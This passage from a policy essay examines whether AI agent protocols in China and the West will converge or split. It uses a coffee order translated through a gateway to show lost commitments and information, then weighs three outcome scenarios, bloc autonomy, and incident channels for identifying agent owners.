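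Huawei took New IP to a body where governments vote, but its engineers later took the agent protocol to the IETF, where they had to persuade other engineers. This is modest evidence that Huawei expects common formats to come from the open process. We can't infer from this where China would take a proposal on identity or conduct, because governments' support matters much more for those.

### What a gateway cannot translate

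A gateway is a program that connects two systems by converting each one's messages into the other's format. If the chain's agent uses A2A and the roaster's uses the Chinese protocols, a gateway could handle the order as follows:

1. It converts the roaster's description into an Agent Card that the chain's agent can read.
2. It checks the roaster's Chinese identity code and tells the chain what it found.
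3. It converts the chain's request for 18 bags by 3 July into the Chinese message format.
4. It converts the roaster's acceptance back into an A2A message.

Even if the gateway does all this correctly, the roaster's system may not preserve the commitment. Suppose the chain's system keeps a commitment record, under which an accepted order stays binding until the roaster delivers or the chain releases it. The roaster's system has no such record and treats acceptance as a current plan. The gateway can transmit the word "accepted", but it cannot make the roaster's system record a duty. When cheaper buyers disappear and a better offer arrives, the roaster's agent has no record requiring it to keep 18 bags aside.

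Translation can also destroy information. If one system has separate messages for declining an offer and abandoning an accepted order, and the other uses "rejected" for both, the gateway must translate both messages as "rejected". Even better translation software could not later recover which was meant, because the message no longer contains the distinction.

A gateway's operator could solve part of the problem by taking responsibility for the deal. It could keep the commitment record, hold a deposit from the roaster, and pay the chain if the coffee did not arrive. Banks have long played a similar role in foreign trade. Under a letter of credit, the buyer's bank promises to pay the seller when it receives documents such as proof of shipment, and banks in many countries follow the same published rules. The traders can then rely on their banks without trusting each other's legal systems.

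The operator would then be a guarantor as well as a translator and would charge for the risk. It would see both sides' messages, perhaps including their price limits, so each firm and government would care who ran the gateway. A licensed Chinese gateway might be unacceptable in Chicago, and an American one in Kunming.

### Three outcomes and their signs

Agents could end up sharing one system, sharing formats but following separate rules on identity and commitments, or sharing nothing. The signs below would help show which outcome is becoming more likely.

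| | One shared system | Shared formats, separate rules | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coffee order | One credential and one commitment record work in both countries | The firms register twice or use a guarantor, and their contract chooses the rules | The agents cannot deal directly, so people or brokers handle the order |
| Law | Each government accepts the other's credentials and test results | China requires its identity code but allows foreign formats | Either government forbids foreign protocols or foreign agents |
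| Software | The Chinese protocols and A2A merge or follow one international standard | Developers' toolkits support both, and companies sell gateways | Chinese platforms drop MCP and A2A, and operators close gateways |
| Organisations | Chinese and Western members write rules on commitments together | Huawei and Alibaba stay in the foundation while separate Chinese work continues | Chinese companies leave, and joint IETF proposals end |

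The middle outcome seems most likely on present evidence. Companies gain from formats that reach more customers, while governments want control over who may operate an agent and who is liable for it. The WAPI case ended in much the same way. But this judgment is based on a market in which few agents from different firms interact, and a serious attack by one country's agents on the other could change both governments' priorities within weeks.

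A new protocol in China is weak evidence of full separation between the blocs, since a product can support two protocols. A law against supporting the second protocol would be much stronger evidence. Another meeting between the US and China would not show that a shared system is coming unless the two governments agreed to accept each other's records or tests.

### Autonomy, experiment and conflict

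The case for some division starts with the risk of depending on foreign providers. Zweifel-Keegan mentions an abrupt order from the US administration, later reversed, that made Anthropic cut off foreign access to its latest models. A Kenyan cooperative that relied on one of those models could have lost its agent overnight through a decision Kenya had no part in. If the agent's identity credential had also come from an American registry, switching to another model might not have been enough.

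A second source of models and credentials would give Kenya an alternative, but having two blocs does not automatically make other countries autonomous. Zweifel-Keegan observes that a country that adopts open Chinese models may still depend on China's technical choices. Kenya would gain more if it could combine a Chinese model, an American message format and a Kenyan registry. That requires shared formats and would be impossible if the blocs were fully separate.

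Division between blocs can also help people learn which rules work. Suppose two untested commitment rules each have an independent 50% chance of working well. If both blocs adopt the same rule, it has a 50% chance of working, but if they adopt different rules, the chance that at least one works is 75%. The bloc with the worse rule benefits only if it copies the other, and governments that see standards as a contest may refuse. Smaller groups of countries or private marketplaces could also run the same experiment without dividing along political lines.

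The strongest reason to worry about dividing agreements by bloc is that a fault could look like an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, asks how Beijing or Washington could assure the other that a break-in by AI agents was not deliberate. If an agent with a Chinese identity code started interfering with an American port and American investigators could not find out who ran it, they might suspect the Chinese government, even if the agent belonged to a logistics company and had malfunctioned. The suspicion would be harder to dispel the longer it took to identify the owner.

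Separate systems can also contain damage. If every agent relied on the same identity service, one stolen key could let an attacker impersonate firms in both countries, and a faulty update could stop trade everywhere. Countries can instead run separate registries with separate keys and still tell each other, in an emergency, who owns an agent.

The incident channel could carry such requests. A domestic authority would check each request before identifying an owner from its registry, so that neither government could use the channel to look up the other's critics or companies at will. The two governments would have to agree on what counts as an emergency and who answers at each end, but not on whether a seller's agent may bluff.
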